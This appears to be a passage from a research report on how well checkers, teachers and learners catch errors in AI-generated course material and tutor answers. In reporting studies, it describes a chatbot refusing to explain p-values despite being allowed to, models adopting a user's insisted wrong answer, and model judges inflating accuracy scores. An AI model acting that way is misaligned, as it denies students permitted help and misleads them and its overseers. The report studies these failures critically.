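Repeating a test on the same items adds less information than the number of runs suggests. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, also tested the model that grades their work. For each of 109 criteria, the researchers ran the grader three times on a clean spreadsheet and three times on one with a deliberate violation. It missed the violation in 11 of 327 runs (3.4 percent) and wrongly rejected the clean spreadsheet in one of 327 (0.31 percent). But each set of 327 verdicts came from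 109 spreadsheets, and the grader graded the same spreadsheet correctly in all three runs 95 percent of the time. The uncertainty is therefore closer to that of a sample of 109 than one of 327.

Questions from the same lesson are related in a similar way. If a lesson gives the wrong orbital period, five of its quiz questions may repeat the error, and a checker that recognizes it once will probably catch all five. A sample of 50 questions therefore gives a better estimate of how many errors remain if each question comes from a different lesson than if they all come from one.

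### Scores given by models

Labelling thousands of claims by hand is slow, so developers often ask a language model to score the text, as Faria and colleagues did for TeachMateGPT. A faithfulness score measures whether the source supports the text, but not whether the source is right, and its accuracy depends on the model's judgement.

Suppose a share *p* of the claims in a lesson is unsupported, and the judge catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *a* of the others. It will then flag

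*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *a*

of all the claims. At GauntletScore's rates (77.2 percent for *s* and 18.1 percent for *a*), it would flag 21.1 percent of the claims in lessons where 5 percent were unsupported, and 19.0 percent where only 1.5 percent were. A large improvement in the lessons would hardly show.

If *s* and *a* are known, a researcher can work backwards to *p*, but a small error in *a* can change the answer a lot. Suppose the detector flags 19.0 percent of the claims in a new set of lessons. If its false-alarm rate is 18.1 percent, as before, then 1.5 percent of the claims are unsupported. If the rate is 16 percent on these lessons, the answer is 4.9 percent. Somebody has to label a sample of the lessons by hand to find out which rate is right, though a model can then extend those labels to more material.

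Model judges can also overrate factual accuracy. On a scale of 1 to 5, Dong and colleagues found that their judge scored it 0.83 points too high on average when it ran on Gemini and 0.66 points too high when it ran on a GPT model. The result is based on 12 videos, but it is worrying because inflated scores can hide remaining errors.

The same paper shows how human labels can stop being independent of the judge they are used to test. A researcher set the reference scores after reading the experts' ratings and the judge's commentary. The judge's scores differed from these reference scores by 0.55 points on average, and from the experts' blind ratings alone by 0.85. Some of the gap may reflect real mistakes in the blind ratings, like the one about meiosis, but the judge's commentary had also helped shape the reference scores that produced the lower figure. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this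 and use the blind ratings as their main comparison with people.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data analysis in several stages. Its three model judges agreed only moderately with experts and disagreed with one another, so the paper reports the experts' estimates. In cases where an agent should have stopped, automatic scoring of the agents' steps put their accuracy at 17 percent, while experts who assessed the reports put it at 50 percent.

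By contrast, the grader in *MBABench-2.0* was right in 98.2 percent of its verdicts. Its task may have been easier, because it checked spreadsheets for unambiguous violations of explicit criteria, rather than judging whether a lesson was true. A developer who wants to rely on a model judge should test it in the same way on lessons, and publish its misses and false alarms next to its scores.

### What current models get wrong

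GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini are no longer the best models available, so the CODE-GEN figures probably overstate the number of errors in questions written today. No comparable count exists for course material written by the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from general tests of factual accuracy.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks models factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets them decline to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score adds points for correct answers and subtracts points for wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. The difference between the two figures therefore implies that the model answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 9 percent or so.

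The test's separate "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right, including those it declined. For Claude Fable 5.2 this is roughly 12 out of 21, or 57 percent. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, at 4 percent, so they gave wrong answers to at most 4 percent of all the questions, whatever their accuracy. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, came next with 8 percent. A model can get a low rate by declining almost everything it doesn't know, even if it knows very little.

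The 12 percent figure does not apply to lessons, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most school facts are probably that easy. But a lesson generator can still either guess or decline to answer, so a school that wants few errors might reasonably prefer one that gives somewhat fewer correct answers and declines more often.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on more ordinary material, ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so error rates are much higher than in normal use. The selection may also favour newer models, because it includes questions that older models got wrong but leaves out any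 that only the new model would get wrong.

Both results concern models working without a course's sources. Giving a model the right document helps but does not eliminate errors. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, scores recall, search and the use of a supplied document separately. Gemini 3 Pro, the top model overall in December 2025, scored 69.0 percent on the part with a supplied document. Newer models have probably improved on this. Using a supplied document matters more for a checker than recall does, so the score on that part is the most relevant one.

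Better generators also change what a checker's results mean. If a newer generator gave wrong answer keys for only 5 of 1,000 questions, a validator with CODE-GEN's catch rate of 67 percent would catch three or four of them and, at the same false-alarm rate as before, reject about 40 good questions. Fewer than one in ten of its rejections would be justified, compared with 42 percent in the study. The newer generator's errors would probably also be harder to catch than GPT-4.1's, so the validator might catch less than 67 percent of them. Anyone who changes the generator has to measure the validator again, and because five natural errors are too few to measure a catch rate, they will have to add errors to some questions deliberately.

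## Checking answers before students see them

Talaver and Vakaliuk's program takes about a minute per check, which would be too slow for a conversation. A teacher can set a doubtful quiz question aside until the next day, but a student who asks a course assistant when an assignment is due expects a reply in seconds.

Students' questions are also unpredictable. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes an assistant that misread the formula for a computer's average memory access time and so gave a wrong result. A textbook would contain the formula but not the answer for a student's own numbers, so an entailment check would have to redo the calculation.

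Usually nobody edits an AI tutor's answer before a student reads it. In a British classroom trial, human tutors supervised an AI tutor and could change its drafts before pupils read them. They flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the human tutor changed it to 3. Without a human tutor, a program has to decide whether to send an answer, add a warning or refuse.

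### An answer's path through Jill Watson

Jill Watson, Georgia Tech's course assistant, is a well-documented example of a check that runs before the student reads anything. The 2023 proposal offered a choice between supplying ChatGPT with course material beforehand and checking its answer afterwards. The version in the team's 2024 paper, *Jill Watson*, does both:

1. ChatGPT rewrites the question so that it makes sense alone. "When is it due?" becomes "When is Assignment 2 due?"
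2. ChatGPT sorts the question into one of four groups: greetings, questions about Jill Watson itself, questions that need the course documents, and irrelevant questions. Irrelevant questions get a fixed, polite request to rephrase.
3. The program searches the course documents and keeps the 20 passages most similar to the question. It compares the question with both the text of each passage and a summary of it, because a summary can connect an exam with a date printed on another line.
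4. ChatGPT receives the best five passages, with instructions to use only those, cite the page, and say that it doesn't know if they do not contain the answer. If it declines, the program tries the next five, and so on through all 20.
5. ChatGPT judges whether the five passages imply the answer.
6. If they do, the student gets the answer. If they don't, the student gets the same answer with a warning to check it.

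A filter for abusive content also screens the question and the answer.

The program refuses to answer only at steps 2 and 4, so an answer that fails the entailment check still reaches the student, as the invented book did in the 2023 test. Goel (2024) writes in *The Return of Jill Watson* that the "validated response is then returned to the student", which makes the check sound stricter than it is.

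The order of the steps also means that a wrong answer can end the search too early. Suppose the first five passages are about Saturn's rings and moons, and the sixth gives Saturn's orbital period. If ChatGPT replies that it doesn't know the period, the program moves on to the next five passages and finds the answer, 29 years. If ChatGPT instead writes "12 years" from memory, the answer fails the entailment check, but the program sends it with a warning and never gets to the sixth passage. Moving on to the next five passages after a failed check would fix this, but the wait would be longer.

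Each step needs the result of the one before, so the delays add up. An answer from the first five passages takes five calls to ChatGPT (to rewrite the question, sort it, write the answer, confirm that it is an answer, and check entailment), and an answer from the last five takes 11. The first classroom version replied in 6.8 seconds on average, but it lacked the entailment warning, so the full system was probably slower.

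### The 2024 test

The team compared Jill Watson with OpenAI's Assistants service, which also answers from uploaded files. Both systems used GPT-3.5 Turbo. Four students wrote 150 questions from the syllabus, e-book and video transcripts of one course on AI. They deliberately included some that the documents could not answer, for which the right reply was "I don't know". Human graders compared the replies with reference answers and marked each one pass or fail. The graders agreed well with each other (kappa 0.76), and they then classified the failures.

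Two versions of the results are in circulation. Goel's essay of April 2024 gives one, which Georgia Tech (2025) repeated in a news story in September 2025. The paper gives slightly different numbers. In both, the "harmful" percentages are shares of the failures, so the table also converts them to shares of all answers:

| | Jill Watson | OpenAI's Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Essay: correct | 78.7% | 30.7% |
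| Essay: harmful, as a share of failures | 2.7% | 14.4% |
| Essay: harmful, as a share of all answers | 0.6% | 10.0% |
| Paper: correct | 76.7% | 31.3% |
| Paper: harmful, as a share of failures | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Paper: harmful, as a share of all answers | 1.3% | 11.3% |

The news story correctly describes the 2.7 percent as a share of Jill Watson's errors, but then describes the Assistant's harmful failures as "occurring 14.4% of the time", as if that figure were a share of all its answers. Whichever version is right, more than one in five of Jill Watson's answers failed.

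The paper's figures are safer to quote than the essay's. They correspond exactly to 35 failures for Jill Watson, two of them harmful, and 103 for the Assistant, 17 of them harmful. The essay's figures for Jill Watson are inconsistent, since its pass rate gives 32 failures but its breakdown of them fits 37. Jill Watson gave only two harmful answers in 150, so its true rate of harmful answers could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.7 percent.

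"Harmful" is also much narrower than "false", since graders used it for misleading answers that could hurt a student. They classified 22 of Jill Watson's 35 failures as "confusing", which covers both indisputably wrong answers and answers full of irrelevant material. Up to 16 percent of all Jill Watson's answers could therefore have been false. At least 11 failures were neither harmful nor confusing, and some were probably needless refusals.

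The test does not show how much the entailment check helped, because the team did not run Jill Watson without it. The paper also does not explain how graders treated a wrong answer that carried a warning. They suspected poor retrieval in 70 of the Assistant's failures but only 20 of Jill Watson's, so better search probably explains most of the difference. The team chose the entailment prompt that caught the most unsupported answers, but did not publish its catch rate or its false alarms.

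This appears to be the latest published count of Jill Watson's errors, and the system has changed since. A newer version, MuDoC, answers with text and pictures from the textbook. The project page for *Jill Watson* reports that a Georgia Tech course used it in autumn 2025. *AI ALOE Newsletter Spring 26* (2026) has pages on Jill Watson and on suppressing hallucinations, but they give no error rates.

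*Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2026) describes MuDoC, in which GPT-4.1 can search several times, or ask the student what they mean, before it answers. Each citation links to a highlighted passage in the textbook, so the student can check a claim with one click. The steps described do not include an entailment check. MuDoC also displays its answer while GPT-4.1 is still writing it, so a student could read a false sentence before any check of the whole answer began. A program could check each sentence before displaying it, but the text would appear more slowly.

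Their trial measured how much 124 people learned about cell division and how much they liked the system, but not how often its answers were right.

### CyberRAG and its map of concepts

CyberRAG, a question-answering system for cybersecurity students, checks answers against an ontology, a formal map of a field's concepts and the relationships allowed between them. In *Ontology-Aware RAG for Improved Question-Answering in Cybersecurity Education*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) took the ontology from an existing database, and three experts reviewed it. It has 12 types of entity, such as attackers, tools and vulnerabilities, and 68 permitted links between them. For example, an attacker can exploit a feature, and a security team can analyze one.

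CyberRAG's generator is prompted to answer from its own knowledge if the retrieved document lacks the facts, so checking its answers is useful in principle. A second model, the validator (Llama 3 8B), receives the question, the answer and the ontology, and gives a score from 0 to 1 for whether the question and answer belong to the ontology's field and follow its relationships. The program withholds any answer that scores below a threshold. In one example, the generator gave a reasonable answer to a question about making money in the stock market, but the validator scored it 0.10 and the student got a refusal.

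Zhao and colleagues tested the validator by mixing cybersecurity questions with questions from four general collections. It passed 89.6 percent of the cybersecurity questions and between 0.4 and 8 percent of those from each general collection. They stress that the pass rate fell in an almost perfectly straight line as they added general questions. This is not further evidence, because mixing two groups with fixed pass rates always gives a straight line.

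The validator is therefore a good filter for off-topic questions, but in a class that mostly stays on topic, many of its refusals would go to students with legitimate questions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are about cybersecurity. At the measured rates, the validator would block about 94 of those and 92 to 100 of the other 100, so about half of all refusals would be for cybersecurity questions. Some of those 94 blocked answers may have been wrong, but the test did not record whether blocked answers were correct.

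The test also did not include wrong answers about cybersecurity, although Zhao and colleagues write that the threshold can filter out incorrect answers. An ontology of this kind seems badly suited to that, because it contains types of things and relationships, while most errors in a student's answer would be about particular values. An astronomy ontology might contain the rule "a planet orbits a star", which would rule out the claim that the Sun orbits Saturn. But it would not rule out "Saturn orbits the Sun in 12 years", although the correct figure is 29 years. Planting errors in the expert answers would show how many the validator blocks.

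The other measures used to evaluate CyberRAG mostly compare the wording of its answers with expert answers. They can miss factual errors, because two answers that differ only in one number would get nearly the same score.

### Passing questions to an instructor

*RAGent*, by Vetluzhskikh and Alam, describes an assistant of the same name for a data science course at the University of Maryland. It sorts questions by their similarity to the course material and by the course terms they contain. If the closest passage has a similarity of at least 0.78, GPT-4o answers from the passages. If the question seems relevant but no passage is close enough, RAGent acknowledges the gap and saves the question for an instructor, whose answer then goes into the source collection. This is a sensible use of a refusal, because the next student who asks can get an answer.

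RAGent's reported accuracy of 95 to 96.5 percent measures how well it sorts questions into those within the course and those outside it, not how well it answers them. The published rates for the largest test are possible only if 387 to 390 of its 400 questions were within the course, although the paper describes the two groups as balanced. The rates also imply that RAGent misclassified ten of the remaining 10 to 13 questions as within the course. The high accuracy therefore gives little reason to trust RAGent with questions outside the course.

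Vetluzhskikh and Alam also report an average of 1.9 incorrect answers per session in a trial with 125 students, but they don't say how many questions students asked per session. The error rate would be 19 percent if students asked ten questions per session and about 5 percent if they asked 40. Students rated RAGent 7.85 out of 10 on average, and only seven of the 125 did not want it in the course.

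In *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge*, an instructor can look through answers students have already read and write better versions, which the program immediately adds to the source collection. The assistant ran in a fluid mechanics course in autumn 2023, but few students used it, and the paper gives no error rate.

This design protects later students but not the one who asked first, who would need a message with the correction. The program also adds the new text without removing the passage that led to the mistake, so a later search could find both.

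The same assistant lets an instructor set, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far the model may go beyond the course documents. At 0, it should use only those documents. However, the published prompt only tells the model to decline questions "outside your knowledge", and a language model's knowledge extends well beyond a fluid mechanics course.

### Wrong answers and refusals

An assistant's error rate means little without the number of questions it answers, because it can avoid errors by refusing to answer. According to *AI-Powered Learning* (2020), the 2016 version of Jill Watson answered about 20 percent of questions and was right about 80 percent of the time when it did. The 2019 version answered more than 96 percent and was right more than 86 percent of the time. Out of 100 questions, that is about 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones for the older version, and about 83 right and 13 wrong for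 the newer one. The newer version was more accurate and far more useful, but it gave students about three times as many wrong answers.

A simple rule shows when an answer is worth the risk. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −*c*. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering is better on average than refusing when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If the harm is nine times as large as the good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

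The right value of *c* depends on the question. A wrong deadline can lose a student the marks for an assignment, while a poor definition does less damage if the textbook page is one click away. Unfortunately, Jill Watson did worst on syllabus questions, such as those about deadlines. In tests before its use in class, it got about 75 to 80 percent of them right, compared with more than 90 percent of textbook questions, according to Goel. At 75 to 80 percent accuracy, answering is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is less than three or four times as bad as a right one is good. Students also often asked the fluid mechanics assistant about exam dates and homework deadlines.

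A course could avoid much of the problem with dates by having an ordinary program look them up in a table. The older Jill Watson worked roughly this way, using a database of assignments with their deadlines and rules. It gave passing answers to only 26 percent of the 150 questions in the 2024 test, presumably because many of them were about the course content. It would work well alongside a language model, with each answering the questions it handles best.

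Refusing more often also has a downside. *EduWild* (2026), which catalogues failures of chatbots that teachers set up, describes a chatbot that refused to explain what a p-value is, saying it could not give answers. Its instructions, though, explicitly allowed it to explain concepts. A student who gets several refusals like this may switch to a general chatbot that has no check.

A missing fact can also lead to a false denial. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a system that was asked how much money a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved passage covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the system answered that the company had raised nothing. Similarly, a course assistant that retrieves a passage with no mention of a final exam could tell a student that there isn't one. An entailment check should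 catch this error, since a passage that doesn't mention an exam does not imply that there is none.

### Errors that carry over to the next question

A student who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot often asks a follow-up question based on it. In an example in *EduWild*, a student asks for the derivative of *x*³ and the chatbot answers 3*x* instead of 3*x*². When the student repeats the wrong answer, the chatbot confirms it. This may make the student more confident, although the second reply was not an independent check.

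Jill Watson uses the earlier conversation when it rewrites the question, when it searches, and when ChatGPT writes the answer. Suppose it has wrongly told a student that Saturn's orbit takes 12 years, and the student asks, "So how long is each season there?" The rewritten question may include the 12 years, and ChatGPT may divide by four and answer "about three years". If the retrieved passages do not mention seasons, the entailment check can at best add a warning, which would not show that the mistake was in the previous answer.

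A wrong answer earlier in a conversation can mislead a model even when it has good evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models all the evidence needed for a correct answer, but placed a confident wrong answer from the assistant earlier in the conversation. One model, Nemotron, lost 102 correct answers and gained 18, so its accuracy fell by 16.1 percentage points. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 points for another model, gpt-oss.

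The models did not always repeat the mistake. Without a wrong answer in the conversation, gpt-oss answered 468 questions correctly. When the user insisted on a wrong answer, it adopted that answer for 19 of these questions and declined to answer 34. An earlier error can also lead a model to answer a question it had rightly declined. Gemma, a third model, had declined to answer 383 questions. With a confident wrong answer in the conversation, it still declined 190 of them but adopted the wrong answer for 160. A course assistant that correctly declines questions when tested on them one at a time may therefore do much worse in a real conversation.

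Students sometimes catch errors themselves. In one classroom conversation, Jill Watson expanded RPM, the name of a project, as "Resource Planning and Management". The student objected, and Jill Watson gave the correct expansion, Raven's Progressive Matrices, a type of visual puzzle. This worked because the student already knew the first version was wrong. A model that readily accepts a correct objection may also accept a mistaken one, as the results with insistent users suggest.

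One partial remedy is to withhold the conversation history from the checker. The generator needs the history to interpret "there", but the checker can work with a self-contained question, the new answer and passages from a fresh search. The program that rewrites the question should fill in names but leave out facts from earlier answers, so that "there" becomes "on Saturn", not "on Saturn, which takes 12 years to orbit the Sun". The checker should also search for the facts behind a calculation. For the question about seasons, it would look up Saturn's orbital period, find that it is 29 years and calculate that a season lasts about seven years. The assistant could then correct both answers, starting with the one the student has already read.

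## Teachers' review and the effect of missed errors on learners

When a system such as TeachMateGPT or the AI Textbook Auditor leaves the final decision to a person, the number of errors that reach pupils depends on both what the checker finds and what that person notices.

### What a teacher needs in order to check

In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (November 2026), Farooq, Khan and Raza describe interviews with 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan. One computer science teacher with 19 years' experience had AI write a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI to write tests, but compared each one with the textbook.

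Some of the remaining two-thirds of the questions may have been accurate but outside the syllabus, which is still a serious fault when pupils will sit an exam on that textbook.

Several teachers said that checking takes subject knowledge. One failed twice to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI's help and succeeded only after going back to the textbook. Another warned that AI can give wrong content a polished structure, and that a teacher who doesn't know the subject will pass the errors on. A checker would help such teachers most, but they are also the least able to tell a correct flag from a false alarm. Farooq and colleagues recommend showing each generated question next to the textbook passage it draws on, which would make the two easier to compare.

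Checking also takes time, and some schools leave teachers less of it than others do. A mathematics teacher at a government school had classes of 50 to 70 pupils and lost a month of lessons to duties such as polio campaigns and elections. The teacher expected colleagues with that kind of backlog to stop worrying about whether AI's effects were good or bad. The interviews record only what people said they did. Nobody observed them checking, so we don't know how many errors they caught.

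Teachers need to catch some faults that even a perfect fact-checker would miss. *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?*, Aniefuna's November 2026 article for EdSurge, describes seven American mathematics teachers, with 521 students between them, who used ChatGPT to adapt problems to students' interests. For a lesson on circles, radius and diameter, ChatGPT suggested Minecraft, a game whose world is made of blocks. That is a bad way to teach circles, but the suggestion might contain no false statement for a checker to flag. The teachers spent extra time adapting what ChatGPT gave them, and Candace Walkington, one of the researchers, would not say in general whether the time was worth it.

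### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers first described it in aviation. For a teacher, it would mean approving a false sentence because the checker passed it, or changing a true one because the checker flagged it.

Wrong AI suggestions can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

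The effect was much smaller among teachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work wrongly marked 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so anyone could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

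| Suggested mark of 5 | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance by 0.3 points, or 22 percent, when the mark was too harsh, but made no clear difference when the mark was too lenient.

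A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points off. More worryingly, both columns show that teachers removed on average only about half of that error, or less, whoever had supposedly made it. Some of the remaining error may reflect the teachers' own views on marking, which can't be separated out because no group marked the work without a suggestion. But the result is still poor, given that the teachers had the answers printed on the page.

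Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label mainly affected younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, though some of these differences between groups are uncertain. They attribute the effect largely to teachers' belief that a harsh AI is competent. That explanation is doubtful, because teachers in the study rated the human marker as more able than the AI in both versions.

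Reviewers catch some kinds of error far more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The workers caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31 percent of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for which figures counted, although the rules were on the screen. Teachers would probably also catch a garbled name on a map, such as "Venecky", far more often than a plausible but wrong explanation of the seasons.

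Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the other workers did. They therefore missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Workers who were enthusiastic about AI missed more errors than sceptical ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect.

There is also evidence that automation bias is weaker in real professional work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their own jobs. In a trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists mostly spotted the AI's hallucinations,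 which they reported in 6.5 percent of its responses. The cardiologists made that count themselves, so it may leave out hallucinations that none of them noticed.

### Flags, warnings and a "verified" label

None of these experiments gave teachers the same lesson with and without a checker's flags, or put the word "verified" next to a false sentence. The radiology experiment is probably the closest, because a "verified" label on a false sentence is also a confident wrong suggestion. The experts who saw the validator's verdict before judging CODE-GEN's questions were in a similar position. The label likely affects how carefully people read, but the size of that effect among teachers is unknown.

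Warnings seem to help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 percent of people warned that the AI could be wrong later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 percent of those not warned. But self-reports are weaker evidence than errors actually caught, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explaining an AI's decision does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. It also notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A label such as "agrees with page 47", displayed with that page, should therefore be safer than "verified", because the claim is narrower and the teacher can check it quickly.

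*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a registered experiment, may provide a more direct test. Teachers mark work with no AI suggestion, with a suggestion, or with a suggestion and a reason for it, and some of the suggestions are deliberately wrong. The Greek experiment had no group that worked without suggestions.

### The reviewing load

At a precision of 62.5 percent, the figure for the AI Textbook Auditor, 100 flags contain 62 or 63 confirmed errors. The other 37 or 38 checks yield no confirmed error, although some may raise a debatable point worth reading. If a check takes two minutes (an invented figure), the teacher spends 3 hours and 20 minutes on the flags, of which about 75 minutes goes on those 37 or 38. The time per confirmed error is

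minutes per check / precision

which is 3.2 minutes here. At the 18 percent precision estimated earlier for one of the best detectors of 2026, it would be about 11 minutes.

Flags also direct attention away from everything else. Let *s* be the share of errors that the checker flags, *d* the share of those that the teacher recognizes as errors, and *u* the share of unflagged errors that the teacher finds alone. Together they catch

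*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

of the errors. Suppose that a lesson collection has 50 errors, and that a teacher recognizes 90 percent of flagged errors and finds 40 percent of the rest if he or she still reads everything. The table compares a checker that flags 80 percent of errors with one that flags 26 percent, which is the share of all faults that CODE-GEN's validator caught.

| Who checks | Errors caught, of 50 | Errors left |
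|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 20 | 30 |
| 80% checker, teacher reads everything | 40 | 10 |
| 80% checker, teacher reads only the flags | 36 | 14 |
| 26% checker, teacher reads everything | 27 | 23 |
| 26% checker, teacher reads only the flags | 12 | 38 |

If the teacher stops reading the unflagged text, a good checker still increases the number of errors caught, but a weak one reduces it. With these numbers, the checker has to flag at least 44 percent of the errors (0.4 / 0.9) for a teacher who reads only the flagged text to catch as many as they would without it.

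A program could reduce this risk by mixing randomly chosen unflagged passages in with the flagged ones, without marking which are which, so the teacher would have to read each one properly. This would not help with omissions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for medical notes, points out that omissions are especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

### Tutors who approved an AI's messages

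The British trial mentioned earlier, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, best shows how human approval works in a classroom. Over seven weeks in 2025, 17 qualified teachers tutored pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools in mathematics online. In some sessions they wrote to the pupil themselves, and in others they supervised Google's LearnLM, which drafted the messages.

The tutors sent 74.4 percent of the drafts unchanged. Their edits to the rest rarely concerned facts. Of these edits, 44.3 percent changed the pace of the conversation, often because a pupil was getting frustrated by repeated questions, and 19.5 percent changed the tone.

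The published error rate, five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, may be too low. It comes from a review of only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or replaced, so it leaves out any errors in the other 2,691, which went to pupils unchanged. If the tutors noticed only one error in three, LearnLM made about 15, and ten of them reached pupils. Even then, only 0.4 percent of the drafts would have contained an error.

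LearnLM also had an easier task than most generators. Its prompt contained the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so it did not have to search for anything.

After help from LearnLM and a supervising tutor, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 60.7 percent after help from a human tutor alone and 56.2 percent after a pre-written hint. The advantage over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points. No pupil used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial can't show how much the tutors' approval contributed.

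Doctors, by contrast, rarely used AI-drafted replies to patients in pilots and edited nearly all of those they did use, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. An approval rate of three-quarters could mean that the drafts are good or that tutors have stopped reading them. The British tutors' many edits for pace and tone suggest that they were reading, though they could still have missed wrong numbers.

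### Learners who meet a wrong explanation

Learners catch far fewer errors. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, had an online textbook and access to search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for using it.

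On average, learners had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Learners who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

The gap of about 35 points is probably close to a worst case, since the researchers designed each error to concern the topic the learner was practising. The study was also quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and it measured performance on practice problems, not on an exam weeks later. Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, but if many had, their scores should not have fallen so far.

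Participants with less prior knowledge of statistics had larger drops, as did women. Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots reported fewer errors. Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already knew, which cannot work for someone who knows nothing about the topic yet. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), an early study of ChatGPT, similarly found that students could judge its answers adequately if they knew enough physics, but otherwise had trouble telling an answer that missed the point from a good one.

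A report button may still be useful for shared material. If 30 pupils use the same faulty worksheet and each has an independent 15 percent chance of reporting the error, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent (1 − 0.85³⁰). The real chance is lower because pupils in one class tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge. Most of the class will also have read the error before anyone reports it. In a private conversation with a chatbot, only one pupil can notice the error.

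Students can notice some errors much more easily than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examines AI feedback on statistics exams, gives the example of a student who enters €0.30 and is told the answer should be 30 cents. This is annoying, but most students will see that they were right. In eight other cases, the feedback confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories do not. A student who is just learning the distinction has no reason to doubt that explanation.

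False reassurance may be even harder to notice. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children worked on tasks in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks, while Google's Gemini viewed their screens and talked to them. Researchers categorised 1,170 of its classroom replies. There was a mistake to find in 555 of these cases, and Gemini missed it in 371 (67 percent). One reply wrongly described a child's blocks as now correctly nested. No textbook checker could have caught this, because the evidence was on the child's screen.

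Changing how a chatbot writes helps only partly. A follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that shorter replies made faulty reasoning easier to detect but did not lead learners to consult other sources. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, fewer learners adopted its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A constant warning doesn't help learners tell which answers are wrong. Jill Watson's warning, which appears only when an answer fails the entailment check, could be more informative if the check is reliable.

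Chatbots can also hurt learning in ways other than making errors. The Hechinger Report describes a trial in which students who practised with a tutoring version of ChatGPT did no better on a later test than students who practised alone. The researchers thought the chatbot's errors might have contributed, but they mainly blamed students for using it as a crutch, which a checker would not prevent.

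### Releasing material without human review

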